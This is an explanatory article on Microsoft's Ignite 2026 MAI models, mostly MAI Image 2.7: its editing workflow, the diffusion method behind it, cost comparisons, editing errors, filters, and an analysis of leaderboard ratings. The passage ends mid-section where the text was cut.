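# Microsoft's MAI Image 2.7, MAI Realtime 1, Dragon Copilot Transcribe and Decision 1.1 models

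## What Microsoft released at Ignite 2026

On 17 November 2026, Microsoft announced seven new models in its MAI (Microsoft AI) family at Ignite, its yearly technology conference in San Francisco. Three are for programmers and security teams. Of the other four, MAI Image 2.7 makes and edits pictures, MAI Realtime 1 holds spoken conversations, Dragon Copilot Transcribe turns a medical visit into text, and Decision 1.1 chooses from a fixed set of answers.

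All seven are specialised. A general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempts almost any task a user can describe, but Microsoft is betting that many customers need only one job done, cheaply and very often. 商傳媒's *微軟 Ignite 發表自研 AI 模型 力推企業基礎建設叫陣同業* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the conference, describes the launch as the start of a price war against OpenAI, Microsoft's long-time partner, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

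### The seven models

- **MAI Cyber 2 Flash** finds security holes in software and writes the patches.
- **MAI Code 2** writes and changes program code.
- **MAI Code 2 Flash** does the same work faster and more cheaply. "Flash" is Microsoft's label for the quick, low-cost version of a model.
- **MAI Image 2.7** generates pictures from written descriptions and edits existing ones.
- **MAI Realtime 1** takes in speech and answers in speech.
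- **Dragon Copilot Transcribe** writes out what doctors and patients say to each other, inside Dragon Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for clinicians.
- **Decision 1.1** gives a probability to each of a fixed set of answers, so that a piece of software can choose its next step.

The count of seven models comes from the title of Microsoft AI's announcement, *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026). The announcement's line-up begins with the cybersecurity model, the two coding models and MAI Image 2.7. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft annuncia sette modelli AI* (2026), an Italian article that cites the announcement, adds MAI Realtime 1 and Dragon Copilot Transcribe.

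That makes six models, and the seventh is less certain. *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (gen-ai.news, 2026), from a summary site, includes Decision 1.1 in the seven. Punto Informatico omits it but mentions a Flash variant of the image model, which could bring the total to seven if counted separately. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI* (Dotson, 2026) reported the release of Decision 1.1 from Ignite the same day, so only its inclusion in Microsoft's count of seven depends on the summary site, the weaker source.

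### Who makes them

Microsoft AI, the division led by Mustafa Suleyman, develops the MAI models. According to eWeek's *Microsoft Launches MAI-Image-2, Its Most Advanced AI Image Model Yet*, Suleyman moved in November 2025 to run the company's Superintelligence team full-time. The division describes its long-term aim as "Humanist Superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that serves people and organisations instead of replacing them. Its products so far are more everyday, and include the image, voice and transcription models. Dragon Copilot Transcribe is a medical model related to MAI-Transcribe-2, the division's general transcription model.

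Decision 1.1 belongs to a separate line. Its full name is Microsoft-Decision-1.1, without the MAI prefix, although gen-ai.news and some others write "MAI Decision 1.1". It succeeds Microsoft-Decision-1, which Microsoft released in October 2026. The menu of models on Microsoft AI's website lists transcription, voice, images, code, security and reasoning, but not decisions. Dotson reports that Decision 1.1 builds on Google's Gemma 4.

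Gemma 4 is the *base model* here, an already trained model that a developer uses as a starting point. Training it further for a specific job is called *post-training*. Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) gives an example. Microsoft AI post-trained a small coding model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, to work inside GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers. It then trained the resulting model further on spreadsheet tasks in Excel. Because both specialized models came from the same base model, neither had to learn language or logic from scratch.

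### From the first seven to the second

The Ignite list was Microsoft's second set of seven models in under six months. In April 2026 the division had offered developers just three, for transcription, speech and images (Suleyman, *Announcing 3 new world class MAI models, available in Foundry*, 2026). On 2 June, at its developer conference, Build, Microsoft announced the first seven: two image models, one transcription model, two models that read text aloud, a coding model, and MAI-Thinking-1, the company's first reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. Some were variants of the same base models (Windows Central, *Microsoft launches seven in‑house AI models to cut developer costs*, 2026). Microsoft added a higher-quality image model in July, new image and transcription models in September, and live transcription, new voices and its first decision model in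 October. On 3 December it released a preview of a newer general transcription model (Microsoft, *MAI-Transcribe-2.5*, 2026), so the model behind Dragon Copilot Transcribe was the newest of its line for only about two weeks after Ignite.

### Where the models run

Developers reach most of these models through Microsoft Foundry, a cloud service where they choose a model, connect it to their own software and pay for what they use. Foundry also has tools for testing an application and monitoring it once customers are using it. *GPT-6 Astra, Sol, and Luna for production AI agents in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026) announced OpenAI's GPT-6 models for the same service in September, so Microsoft offers its own models alongside the ones it claims to undercut.

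The MAI Playground is a website where people can try the models before building with them. In April, only people in the United States could use it, according to TestingCatalog's *microsoft releases 3 new models on mai playground* (2026). In August, three months before the release, Microsoft let invited partners test MAI Realtime there, according to 钟's *微软测试首款自研全双工AI语音模型MAI Realtime* (2026). A panel on the test page showed the model's *latency*, the delay between a request and the response.

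In conversation, people notice even short delays. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured about 0.13 seconds from the end of speech to the final text for one of Microsoft's live transcription models, according to 李's October article *微软上新三款语音AI模型*. Averages can hide slow cases, so engineers often quote "P95 latency", the time within which 95 of every 100 requests finish. P95 still leaves out the slowest requests: if 95 take a second or less and five take ten seconds, the P95 is at most one second.

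Microsoft releases models in Foundry in stages. In *public preview* anyone may try a model, but without the guarantees of a finished product, so a careful hospital or bank would not yet build a critical service on it. At *general availability* Microsoft supports the model for production use, meaning in live services that customers depend on. The four models stood at different points when they came out:

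- Decision 1.1 was generally available from the day of the announcement. Brady (2026), in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, gave the same status a week later.
- MAI Image 2.7 was in preview for developers. Brady puts the MAI image models there as a group, without version numbers.
- MAI Realtime 1 was open to developers in Foundry. Punto Informatico names no stage for it. Foundry's separate feature for building voice agents did reach general availability at Ignite, but that is the toolkit and not the model.
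- Dragon Copilot Transcribe works as a part of Dragon Copilot, again with no stage in Punto Informatico's account.

A model's release stage applies to outside developers, and Microsoft can use the model in its own products before it leaves preview. MAI Image 2.7 became the default model in Bing Image Creator, Microsoft's public image generator, while developers still had it only as a preview.

### The argument from cost

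Microsoft's main public reason for making its own models is cost. Microsoft AI argues that customers' spending on AI is rising steeply and that they want models cheap enough to run agents around the clock. An *agent* is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps. For example, an agent asked to move a delivery to Friday might look up the order, check which slots are free, change the booking and send the customer a confirmation. It may call a model at each step, and each call costs money.

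The usual unit of that cost is the *token*, a word or a piece of a word. A model might handle "cat" as one token and split "transcription" into two or three. For image models, pieces of a picture count as tokens in a similar way. When MAI-Image-2 came to Foundry in April, Microsoft charged $5 per million tokens of text input and $33 per million tokens of image output, so a 200-token description cost a tenth of a cent and nearly all of the bill was for the picture. That month, Microsoft charged for transcription by the hour of audio and for synthetic speech by the character.

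Cost per task, the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used, is what matters to someone running thousands of agents. A model with a lower price per token can cost more per task if it uses more tokens. Suppose one model charges $10 per million tokens and needs 50,000 tokens to finish a job, which comes to 50 cents. If another charges $4 per million but needs 200,000 tokens, the same job costs 80 cents.

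Microsoft's boldest comparisons at Ignite concern its coding and security models. Microsoft AI claims that MAI Code 2 achieves 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for about 40% of the price, and 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for 5% of the price. It also claims that MAI Cyber 2 Flash delivers better quality than GPT-6 Astra at less than 2% of the cost per task. These figures don't establish similar savings for image or speech models, which have different competitors, units and tests.

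*Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash*, published by Microsoft AI in July, reports earlier savings for images and speech. Using Microsoft's own image model in PowerPoint instead of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 lowered the cost of GPUs, the chips that run the models, by up to 84%. Switching to its own voice model in its call-centre software lowered GPU costs by up to 89%. These figures are best cases, not averages, and they cover Microsoft's running costs, so customers gain only if the company passes the savings on in its prices.

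Microsoft is a large customer of its AI rivals. Suleyman said in June that the company pays Anthropic a great deal and wants to reduce and eventually eliminate that bill, according to 楊 (2026), in *AI成本大降溫！微軟擴大採用自家模型，科技巨頭策略轉向*. OpenAI still gives Microsoft a discount under their partnership, but the discount will run out, and Suleyman's team wants an alternative ready before Microsoft has to pay the market price. In July, Stan (2026), in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*, described a gradual replacement in which Microsoft was using MAI models for some features of its apps. By 楊's account, the MAI models handled tens of thousands of requests a week in Excel and Outlook, while OpenAI and Anthropic kept most of the traffic in Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

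Microsoft AI also cites control as a reason to build its own models, since it can shape them around Microsoft's products. It reports that after its image model took over the main editing features in OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, people saved 26% more often and P95 latency fell by about a quarter. These results are more telling than a laboratory score because they come from real use, though people may have saved more often for reasons other than better pictures.

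Any claim that a cheap model equals an expensive one depends on how quality was measured. Developers usually use a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test tasks on which they score and compare models. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026), a speech, reports that in June MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97% on the problems of a 2025 mathematics competition and 53% on SWE Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. The speech placed the model alongside Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on the programming test. But according to 楊, the technology site The Decoder found that Microsoft's own published results left MAI-Thinking-1 well behind OpenAI and Anthropic on a range of measures. A model can match a rival on one test and trail on most others, so it matters which test is behind each of Microsoft's comparisons.

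### Training data and distillation

Microsoft also promotes its models by describing how they were trained. The division wrote in July that it had set out to train models on "clean, traceable, enterprise-grade data, without distillation from third-party models". In *distillation*, a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing model's answers to a large number of questions. This is a quick way to gain abilities that someone else paid to develop, but the new model can also pick up the old one's mistakes, and the old one's owner may object to the copying. A traceable record of the training data lowers the risk of a later legal dispute for companies that put AI into their products. At Build, Microsoft made this case by pointing to data it had licensed for commercial use.

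The June phrase, "zero distillation", referred to MAI-Thinking-1. The July statement covers the division's in-house models in general but excludes only distillation from *third-party* models. Microsoft would therefore be free to train a small Flash model on the answers of a larger model of its own, which wouldn't raise the same question of ownership.

Neither statement applies to Decision 1.1. Starting from Gemma 4 is not distillation, because Microsoft built on Google's model itself and did not train a new one on its answers. But Google chose Gemma 4's original training data, so Microsoft's assurance about its own training data doesn't cover it.

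## Making and editing pictures with MAI Image 2.7

MAI Image 2.7 comes in two versions, the full model and the cheaper MAI Image 2.7 Flash. Microsoft launched them together with Canvas, a workspace where people can generate a picture and then edit parts of it without switching tools. Canvas runs on Flash, according to *微软 MAI Image 2.7 登场* (杨, 2026).

Microsoft mostly promotes this release for its editing features. A user should be able to change an object's colour, material or position several times in a row without altering the rest of the picture.

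### From a first idea to a finished file

Suppose a shop has a photograph of a blue enamel kettle on a kitchen counter. The kettle also comes in green, and the shop wants a matching picture without hiring the photographer again.

In Canvas, work can begin with a text prompt or a sketch. A sketch helps when layout matters, because a few lines place an object more exactly than a paragraph of description. The shop would start from its photograph instead, since the picture has to show the kettle it sells. Microsoft AI's product page, *MAI Image 2.7*, also lists visual references and web material as possible inputs. Version 2.6 already accepted both. Microsoft AI's *Pushing the quality-cost frontier with MAI Image 2.6* (2026) describes edits that combine people, products, styles and scenes from separate images, so the shop could put the kettle from one photograph into the kitchen from another.

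Next the user selects the part of the image to change, and can replace it, move it or alter its style. If a picture has three similar kettles, selecting one is quicker than describing it. Developers who send edits through Foundry may still have to describe the part in words. Microsoft's June guide to the MAI image models lists only three parts of an edit request: the model name, the written instruction, and the image as a JPEG or PNG file. The request has no field for a mask, which is a map of the pixels to change. The guide covers version 2.5, and 2.7 may accept more.

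A good instruction specifies what should stay as well as what should change, for example, "Make the enamel dark green. Keep the steel handle, the lettering, the counter and the light from the window." The user then compares the result with the original, corrects any mistakes and repeats the process.

The last step is to export the picture. Both 2.7 models can produce a transparent background, so objects for product shots, logos and icons don't have to be cut out by hand. A file with transparency stores each pixel's opacity as a fourth number alongside its red, green and blue values. PNG files can hold that number but JPEG files can't, so saving the kettle as a JPEG would fill the empty space with a solid colour. It helps to check the cut-out on both a black and a white page before using it, because a pale fringe around the handle won't show on white.

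Version 2.6 can return pictures of up to 2,359,296 pixels, enough for a 1536 by 1536 square or a 2048 by 1152 widescreen picture. The limit for 2.5 was 1024 by 1024, less than half as many pixels. If 2.7 keeps the 2.6 limit, its largest square picture will print at about 13 centimetres across at the usual 300 dots per inch. A 12-megapixel phone photograph has about five times as many pixels as that limit allows, so the edited version would be smaller and less detailed, even if the edit itself were perfect.

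### How the model makes a picture

The fullest technical description is of the previous version. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a *diffusion* model, which starts from random noise and turns it into a picture in stages. The model has 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), not counting those that only convert its input into numbers. It accepts up to 32,000 tokens of context, far more than a description of a simple object needs. Microsoft trained it between 17 April and 22 July 2026 on images paired with detailed captions.

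Version 2.7 very likely works the same way. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.5 Model Card* (2026) and *MAI-Image-2.5-Pro Model Card* (2026) describe the method in almost identical words, so the company kept it through three earlier releases. Any guess about the model's size is less certain.

The training technique is *flow matching*. In its common form, the developer takes a real picture and a field of random noise, and blends them in some proportion *t* between 0 and 1:

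blend = (1 − *t*) × noise + *t* × picture

The network receives the blend, the value of *t* and the caption, and predicts the direction from the noise to the picture, which is picture − noise. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the squared error of that prediction over a vast number of pictures and blends.

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.2 in the noise and 0.8 in the real picture, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Halfway between them, the blend is 0.5, and the network should predict the difference, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. When someone asks for a new picture, there is no real picture to aim for, so the program starts with noise and follows the network's predictions. If it takes four equal steps and the prediction stays at 0.6, each step adds 0.15, and the pixel goes from 0.2 to 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8.

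In practice the prediction changes along the way. Pure noise could turn into any of thousands of different kettles, so the early predictions are roughly an average of them all and determine little more than the layout. Later steps fill in the rim, the handle and the lettering.

The card for 2.6 doesn't give the number of steps, or explain how a source photograph enters the process. In diffusion models that edit pictures, the usual sequence is this:

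1. A text encoder converts the instruction into lists of numbers that represent its meaning.
2. An image encoder compresses the source photograph into a much smaller grid of numbers, which takes far less computing to work on than the full set of pixels.
3. The program creates a grid of random noise for the new picture.
4. The network refines the noise step by step. At every step it takes in both the instruction and the compressed photograph, so the result comes to resemble the photograph except where the instruction calls for something else.
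5. A decoder expands the finished grid into pixels.

So a model of this kind redraws the entire picture, including the parts that weren't meant to change. The counter looks the same afterwards only because the network has reproduced it well. Some editing programs then paste the original pixels back everywhere outside the selected region. This guarantees an unchanged background, but it can leave a visible seam, or a blue reflection on the counter beneath a kettle that is now green. The 2.6 card doesn't mention such a step.

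It also doesn't explain what makes the Flash version faster, beyond calling it an optimised version of the main model. Developers commonly speed up image generation by training a second model to reach a similar picture in fewer steps, or by using a smaller network.

### Choosing between 2.7 and Flash

杨 reports that Microsoft published prices of about $35 per 1,000 images for MAI Image 2.7 and about $10 for Flash, or about 3.5 cents and 1 cent per image. The product page gives no dollar amounts, but it lists Flash at less than half the cost of the main model, which is consistent with those figures.

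Both prices are approximations, because Microsoft has charged for its image models by the token. Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena* lists version 2.5's rates per million tokens as $5 for text input, $8 for image input and $47 for image output. If 2.7 is priced similarly, an edit costs slightly more than a picture made from text alone, because the source photograph counts as input, and each extra reference image adds to the cost.

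Now suppose the shop needs 2,000 product pictures and expects to make three attempts at each.

| Plan | Flash images | 2.7 images | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three attempts on 2.7 | 0 | 6,000 | $210 |
| Two drafts on Flash, final on 2.7 | 4,000 | 2,000 | $110 |
| All three attempts on Flash | 6,000 | 0 | $60 |

Drafting on Flash nearly halves the cost. Even six Flash drafts and a final on 2.7 cost 9.5 cents per finished picture, compared with 10.5 cents for three attempts on 2.7. The same prompt produces a different picture on each model, so a user who likes the composition of a draft needs to submit it to 2.7 as the source image and ask for a refined version.

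Staff time can easily cost more than the pictures themselves. If an employee earning $20 an hour spends 30 seconds checking each picture, each check costs about 17 cents, nearly five times the price of a picture from 2.7. If 70% of the pictures from 2.7 are usable, Flash is cheaper on Microsoft's charges alone as long as at least one in five of its pictures is usable. With the cost of checking included, about 61% of Flash's pictures must be usable for it to break even. A shop could measure its own success rates by running 50 typical pictures through both models and having someone judge the results without knowing which model made which.

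Quotas can also be the deciding factor. In June, Microsoft limited customers to between 2 and 12 requests a minute for version 2.5, depending on their tier, and set the same limits for 2.5 Flash. At those rates, 6,000 pictures would take from a little over eight hours to 50 hours with either model. Microsoft may have set different limits for 2.7, and customers can apply for higher ones.

### How edits go wrong

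Changes outside the region result from the way the model redraws the picture. The shop gets the green enamel it asked for, but a tile behind the kettle has lost its crack and the window light is slightly warmer. Switching between the two versions at the same size reveals most of these changes. Image editors such as Photoshop also have a "difference" setting, which subtracts one picture from the other. Unchanged areas turn black and changed areas appear brighter. A faint glow over the whole picture usually comes from compression, but a bright patch far from the kettle is worth checking. Some changes outside the selection are correct, such as a green reflection from the kettle.

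Text is a weak point because the model produces letters as shapes and has no separate spelling check. Microsoft reports better lettering on labels, posters and packaging in its recent versions. Errors still tend to go unnoticed in small print and numbers, and "1.7 L" on the kettle could come back as "1.1 L" in a convincing typeface. Readers skim familiar words and miss these errors, so it is best to check the text character by character against the approved wording. For prices, ingredients or legal notices, it is safer to leave the space blank and add the text afterwards in design software.

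Small errors accumulate over several rounds because each edit starts from the previous output, so the model copies earlier mistakes and adds new ones. If every round preserved 98% of the kettle's likeness, ten rounds would preserve only about 82%. No single step looks wrong, so each new version needs to be compared with the first photograph as well as the previous version. Applying all the accepted changes to the original in a single instruction avoids this problem, but it makes the instruction longer and the result harder to check. A reasonable compromise is to work out the changes one at a time, then apply them together to the original at the end.

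Microsoft describes strong consistency across repeated edits in the 2.6 card, but neither the card nor the testimonials on the 2.7 page include figures for how often an edit changes areas outside its intended region, garbles a word or drifts. Tao Zhang, a co-founder of the AI agent company Manus, calls 2.7's localised edits accurate, consistent and quick, but Microsoft selected that comment for a sales page.

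Other errors are hard to spot because nothing looks odd. A diffusion model fills gaps with whatever usually appears there, so it may give the kettle a second rivet or a lid of the wrong shape, and only someone who knows the real kettle can catch the mistake. A customer who receives a kettle that differs from the picture can fairly complain. According to Lushbinary, a software firm, Microsoft advises people to review generated pictures before using them in identity, legal, medical, financial or news work, because such details can be plausible but false.

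### Filters and origin marks

For version 2.6, Microsoft filters the training data, checks the prompt before the model runs, and checks the finished image before the user receives it. The image check is necessary because an innocent prompt can produce an unacceptable picture. The main risks Microsoft lists are violence and gore, sexual content, depictions of public figures, and copies of trademarks or other protected material. Microsoft also prohibits using the model to deceive people or impersonate real individuals, but a filter can't detect that intent from a portrait alone.

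Microsoft tested 2.6 with hostile requests and found safety "broadly consistent with the prior model version". It gives no failure rate for either version, so this shows only that the company saw no marked decline. Its developer guide advises developers to add their own filters, since no generative model is immune to prompts written to get around its defences.

These filters look for harmful content and not for mistakes. A kettle with the wrong capacity on its label passes through them without difficulty.

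An origin mark shows later viewers that AI made or altered a picture. The best-known system is Content Credentials, a signed record inside the file that identifies the tool used. Microsoft helped found the group that maintains the standard, and in 2023 it announced that Bing Image Creator would attach these records. The 2.6 card lists no origin mark, and the developer guide leaves the matter to customers, advising them to disclose AI-generated content when they share or publish it. A company that builds on the model should inspect an exported file before assuming that it contains a record. A screenshot copies only the pixels and loses the record, so a missing mark is not evidence of where a picture came from.

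### Versions and the products that use them

The MAI image models that Microsoft offered in the spring could only generate pictures from text. Microsoft added editing with version 2.5 in June and has released something new in the series about once a month since.

| Version | Date in 2026 | What it brought |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 and 2.5 Flash | 2 June | Editing of existing images |
| 2.5 Pro | 23 July | Finer detail and more accurate text, at $106 per million tokens of image output |
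| 2.6 | 14 August | Rebuilt for editing; larger pictures |
| 2.6 Flash | 4 September | Cheaper version of 2.6 |
| 2.7 preview | 27 October | Editing only |
| 2.7 and 2.7 Flash | 17 November | Generation and editing, with Canvas |

凤凰网's *微软MAI-Image-2.7-Preview发布，图像编辑AI全球第二* (2026) reports that the October preview could edit images users supplied, such as photographs, design drafts, screenshots or film stills, but could not yet create them from text. Microsoft aimed it at difficult edits, including changing the lighting, restyling a whole picture and repairing damaged material. People could try it on the MAI Playground and on two sites that rank models, but it had no price and no way to connect to other software until the full release three weeks later. Microsoft had not released the preview's weights (its trained parameters), so customers could not run it on their own machines.

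Bing Image Creator adopted MAI Image 2.5 in the summer and now uses 2.7 by default. Microsoft AI also put 2.5 into PowerPoint for slides and illustrations, and into OneDrive to remove distractions from photographs and clean up backgrounds. It is unclear whether those two programs have since switched to 2.7, so anyone judging the new model by PowerPoint's pictures may be looking at the older one's work.

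The design company Figma is adding MAI Image 2.7 to Weave, its tool for creative work with AI models. Minute, a media company that works with *Sports Illustrated*, has tested the MAI image models for developing concepts and refining designs.

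## What the image rankings show

Microsoft's main evidence for the quality of MAI Image 2.7 is its place in a public ranking. According to 杨, Microsoft cited data up to 16 November in which the model led Artificial Analysis's image-editing table with a score of 1,215. It was four points ahead of OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst at its top setting (max), at about a fifth of the cost.

### How votes become ratings

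Artificial Analysis and Arena, another ranking site, both show voters two images made from the same request, without revealing which model made which, and ask which they prefer. Arena began as a site for comparing chatbots. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues report in *Chatbot Arena* that the site gathered more than 240,000 votes from the public in its first months.

Artificial Analysis' *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology* describes a more controlled test, in which only evaluators screened by the firm can vote. Each editing task consists of a source image and a written instruction. The tasks cover seven kinds of edit across ten areas of use, such as advertising, retail and film. Each model gets one attempt, normally at 1024 by 1024 pixels. The firm randomises which picture appears on the left, gives evaluators short hints about what to look for, and accepts a vote only after they have spent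 a minimum time with both pictures.

A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model then finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes at once. Artificial Analysis reports these on the *Elo* scale, which comes from chess. Only the gap between two Elo ratings has a meaning, because it predicts how often one model beats the other:

A's expected share of wins over B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

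Two models with equal ratings are each expected to win 50% of their head-to-head comparisons. A model with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64%, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%. Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by setting one model, FLUX.2 [dev], at 1,000.

Voters choose the picture they like better, so a model can win even when both pictures are unusable. The test covers only one round of editing, so it misses errors that build up over several rounds. Voters can also easily overlook small changes in the background.

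### Is a four-point lead a lead?

For the November result, (1,211 − 1,215)/400 is −0.01, and 10 to that power is about 0.977. The expected share of votes for MAI Image 2.7 against OpenAI's model is therefore 1/1.977, or 50.6%.

Neither 杨 nor Microsoft's product page gives a margin of error for that lead. In a late-September version of Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard*, the top five models had between about 10,000 and 18,000 votes each, and all had a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 8 points. A similar margin is likely here, which would put MAI Image 2.7 between 1,207 and 1,223 and its rival between 1,203 and 1,219.

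Overlapping intervals don't prove a tie, because part of each interval reflects uncertainty about how the model compares with FLUX.2 [dev], and an error there would move both models' ratings in the same direction. The table also lists the range of places each model could plausibly hold, which is a better guide. In September, Meta's Muse Image was four points ahead of MAI Image 2.5, but their ranges overlapped, at fifth to seventh and sixth to eleventh place. A ten-point gap was enough to separate the ranges of MAI Image 2.6 and its Flash version.

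So the four-point lead in November is very probably indistinguishable from a tie. The intervals may also be a little too narrow, because Artificial Analysis treats every vote as independent, although votes from the same person or on the same prompt may be correlated.

Collecting more votes narrows the range of a model's possible ranks only slowly. In Arena's single-image editing table of 22 May (Arena, 2026), five points separated second place from sixth. Arena gave all five models the same range, second to sixth, even though four of them had between about 177,000 and 518,000 votes.

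A tie for first place is a strong result for Microsoft, especially if the model costs much less. But it doesn't show that people prefer MAI Image 2.7 to its closest rival.

### The October preview and the moving scale

The October preview scored 1,193 and took second place, behind OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (max). 凤凰网 reports that, in Microsoft's breakdown by type of edit, the preview improved on MAI Image 2.6 in all seven types and was best in four: restoring damaged or poor images, making edits that require reasoning about the scene, changing scene and style, and changing text and symbols.

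Its largest lead was 24 points, in scene and style. By the formula, that means winning about 53.4% of votes against the next-best model. This lead is less certain than an overall lead of the same size because it is based on fewer votes. If votes are spread evenly over the seven types, the confidence intervals for each type are about 2.6 times (the square root of seven) as wide as the overall ones.

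Microsoft did not claim first place for the preview in object-level edits (such as recolouring a kettle), in reframing pictures, or in edits that must keep a person recognisable. A shop or a portrait studio could reasonably care more about those scores than about the overall one.

Scores from different dates aren't directly comparable because the scale shifts over time. GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (max) stood at 1,181 in late September and above 1,193 a month later, when it was still ahead of Microsoft's preview. The 22-point difference between 1,193 and 1,215, recorded three weeks apart, is therefore not a reliable measure of how much the model improved.

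Scores shift much more over a longer period. GPT Image 1.5 (high) led Artificial Analysis' *Image Editing Leaderboard* in May with 1,270 points, but had 1,102 by late September. Most of that 168-point drop came from a change in the rating scale, since Google's Nano Banana Pro and a much lower-rated model, FLUX.2 [klein] 9B, each fell by 151 points over the same period. The gaps between models also changed. GPT Image 1.5 went from 27 points ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2 in May to 6 points behind it in September.

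There are several likely causes. The May ratings came from users of the firm's public voting site, while the September ratings combined a recruited panel with public votes from before 2026. Artificial Analysis also replaces some of its prompts every month, in some cases because the higher-rated model wins on them no more often than chance. This helps the test distinguish between models, but it probably also makes the gaps somewhat wider than a customer would see with ordinary requests, where two good models often do equally well.

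Two ratings from the same table on the same day are safe to compare. Microsoft AI makes this comparison on its product page, where MAI Image 2.7 leads 2.6 by 65 points at launch. That is a clear improvement, equivalent to 2.7 winning about 59% of votes between the two. Subtracting September's score for 2.6 from November's score for 2.7 would give 80 points and overstate the improvement.

### Editing and generation are separate tests

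A model that edits images well may be less good at generating them from text. On 19 August, Artificial Analysis announced that MAI Image 2.5 Pro had entered its rankings first in editing and seventh in text-to-image, as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft MAI-Image-2.5-Pro hits No. 1 in image editing* (2026). Six days later, a preview of MAI Image 2.6 came first in editing and second in text-to-image, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft MAI-Image-2.6-Preview takes the top image editing rank* (2026).

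Other companies' models have bigger differences between their editing and text-to-image rankings. Tencent's HunyuanImage 3.5 preview was 15th in editing in late September but 65th in Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*.

Scores can't be compared between the two tables. MAI Image 2.6 placed third in editing with 1,135 points but fifth in text-to-image with 1,148. Both tables set FLUX.2 [dev] at 1,000, but that model isn't equally good at both tasks.

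Arena ranked MAI Image 2.7 fourth for text-to-image in the Art category on 29 November. It scored 1,376 points, 46 behind the leader, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst. Its overall text-to-image rank could be higher or lower.

Image-editing rankings can measure different tasks. On 16 November, the date of Microsoft's figures from Artificial Analysis, Arena ranked MAI Image 2.7 third for edits that combine several images. It was 69 points behind GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, a gap at which Sunburst would win about 60% of comparisons between the two. Artificial Analysis tests specific changes to a single picture and plans a separate benchmark for new pictures based on reference images. Its single-image result is more relevant to the shop that recolours a kettle, while Arena's is more relevant if the shop wants to move the kettle into another kitchen.

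The table below lists the rankings Microsoft's image models have held. The Decoder reported the first two, and Microsoft AI announced those for 2.5 in June and those for 2.6 on 4 September.

| Date | Model | Ranking | Editing | Text-to-image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | MAI-Image-1 | Arena | – | 9th |
| March 2026 | MAI-Image-2 | Arena | – | 3rd |
| June | 2.5 | Arena | 2nd | 3rd |
| 19 August | 2.5 Pro | Artificial Analysis | 1st | 7th |
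| 25 August | 2.6 preview | Artificial Analysis | 1st | 2nd |
| 4 September | 2.6 | Artificial Analysis | 1st | 2nd |
| 4 September | 2.6 | Arena | 2nd | 2nd |
| Late September | 2.6 | Artificial Analysis | 3rd | 5th |
| 27 October | 2.7 preview | Artificial Analysis | 2nd | – |
| 16 November | 2.7 | Artificial Analysis | 1st | – |
| 16 November | 2.7 | Arena | 3rd (several images) | – |
| 29 November | 2.7 | Arena | – | 4th (Art only) |

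Models have not held first place for long. MAI Image 2.6 lost its lead in editing within four weeks, when OpenAI released two new models. MAI Image 2.5 Pro fell further, from first on 19 August to ninth in late September, only partly because of newer rivals. Some of the models above it were older, including Microsoft's own MAI Image 2.5, which costs less than half as much. The two had such close scores that their order means little, but a customer who had paid extra for 2.5 Pro because it ranked first in August would have had good reason to be disappointed.

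### A fifth of which price?

Microsoft's product page, citing Artificial Analysis, says MAI Image 2.7 is 20% of the price of GPT Image 2.6, but doesn't name the setting used. 杨's report says the comparison is with Sunburst at max. Since 2.7 is about $35 per 1,000 images, the comparison implies about $175 for OpenAI's model. That is believable because in September, Artificial Analysis listed the previous Sunburst at max for $210.70 per 1,000 images and MAI Image 2.6 for $38.90, or 18% as much.

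A customer can also run OpenAI's models at a cheaper setting. Arena tested the 2.6 models at Medium, and its Art table for 29 November lists these ratings and median costs per picture:

| Model | Rating | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst (Medium) | 1,418 | $0.05 |
| MAI Image 2.7 | 1,376 | $0.03 |
| GPT-Image-2.6 Flare (Medium) | 1,372 | $0.02 |

Arena lists MAI Image 2.7 at about three-fifths the price of Sunburst. Because Arena rounds prices to the nearest cent, the true ratio could be from about 45% to 78%, but not a fifth. Sunburst scores 42 points higher than MAI Image 2.7, enough to win about 56% of votes between the two. Flare, the other OpenAI model, costs less than Microsoft's and is four points behind it, the same small gap that put Microsoft first on Artificial Analysis.

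These prices are for pictures made from text, so they don't directly contradict a claim about editing. But Arena's table for edits with several images shows a similar pattern. At the rounded prices there, MAI Image 2.7 cost 3 cents per picture. Flare at Medium cost 4 cents and rated 16 points lower, while the older GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst cost 6 cents and rated 69 points higher.

Costs also depend on what people ask for. Arena's median cost for MAI Image 2.6 in the Art category was 9 cents, more than twice the price on Artificial Analysis, which is for a 1024 by 1024 image at default settings. According to 杨, Microsoft notes that its performance and cost comparisons vary with the configuration, task and evaluation method.

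The one-fifth figure is therefore useful to someone who now pays for Sunburst at max and edits single pictures. The saving is probably smaller for anyone else. How much smaller depends mainly on whether the Medium setting edits nearly as well as max, which a buyer can test.

### Testing the models on your own pictures

The shop from the kettle example could compare two models in an afternoon or two:

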